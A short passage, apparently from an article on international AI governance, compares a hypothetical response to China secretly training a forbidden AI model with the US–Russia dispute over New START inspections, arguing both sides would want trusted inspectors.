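Against a country of that size, the most credible response may come from its main rival. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, offers a rough example. After Russia stopped allowing inspections and suspended its participation, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, Wasil and colleagues report. Both countries said they would still observe the treaty's limits on warheads. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States could similarly suspend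 part of an AI agreement, or threaten to train a model of the same size. The threat might deter China, but carrying it out would put a second model above the limit. Doing so on a mistaken suspicion would also be dangerous, so both governments would have reason to want inspectors whose evidence they trusted.
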